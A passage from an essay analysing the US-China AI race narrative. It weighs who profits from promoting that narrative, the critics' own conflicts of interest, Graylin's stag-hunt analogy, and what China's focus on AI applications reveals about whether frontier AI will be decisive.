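Asking whether frontier development and applications compete for resources assumes a clear line between them, which some Chinese institutions don't draw. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, counts robots that run on frontier models as frontier AI. Someone who believes that AGI has to be embodied, as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao does, could buy thousands of robots to reach the frontier, while an American analyst could record the same purchase as evidence that China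 had chosen applications.

### Who gains from the race story

Transformer's article traces how American companies promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models used the same argument in 2024.

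Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on winning the AI race, then started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy and chip companies.

Companies also draw opposite policy conclusions from the AI race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States stays ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, which is a good reason to distrust claims about what the race requires, but a weaker reason to doubt that the race exists.

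A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere, and Graylin, who also thinks laboratories and investors gain from the story, accepts that the competition and many of the security concerns are real. Aschenbrenner's fund could as easily be a result of his beliefs as a motive for them.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded some of the research groups that shaped the chip controls. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. These interests are a reason to discount what either side asks readers to take on trust and to judge the rest on the evidence. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project is poorly supported,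 because no such project has come to light. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research has much stronger support, though the best evidence for it depends partly on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

Even if the critique is entirely correct, it is weaker evidence about applications than it seems. If China isn't racing, the United States may find it easier to stay ahead, but being ahead could be just as valuable.

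Graylin goes further and argues that American strategy is mistaken. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by using AI in its economy. The comparison holds only if one country can't reach superintelligence alone or can't benefit from it alone, which supporters of the race deny. It applies better to safety, because either country could suffer from an AI that the other failed to control.

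If American leaders wrongly assume that China is racing and act on that assumption, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to race. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening words about global dominance made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

### What the choices reveal

A government's choices reflect its circumstances as well as its beliefs. The American lead in frontier AI comes mostly from companies spending their investors' money, so it would be much the same even if no official in Washington believed superintelligence was possible. China has factories and engineers but too few advanced chips, so emphasising applications would make sense whatever its leaders believed.

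China's choice to focus on applications is weak evidence about whether frontier AI will be decisive, because its chip shortage favours applications either way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that frontier AI will be decisive, and that China would choose applications with a probability of 70% if it will be and 90% if it won't. Learning that China has chosen applications should then lower your estimate only to 44%. A choice that China's circumstances didn't already favour would be stronger evidence.

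Similarly, the Pentagon's drone request shows that American officials think cheap autonomous weapons will matter in the next few years, but not that they doubt superintelligence, since an army may have to fight before superintelligence arrives. Michael's willingness to give up conventional weapons is more informative because it involves a trade-off, but that trade-off is between drones and fighter jets rather than drones and frontier models.

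Governments also don't seem to have inside knowledge that would make their bets worth copying. According to Graylin, neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek was achieving until the company became famous in January 2025.
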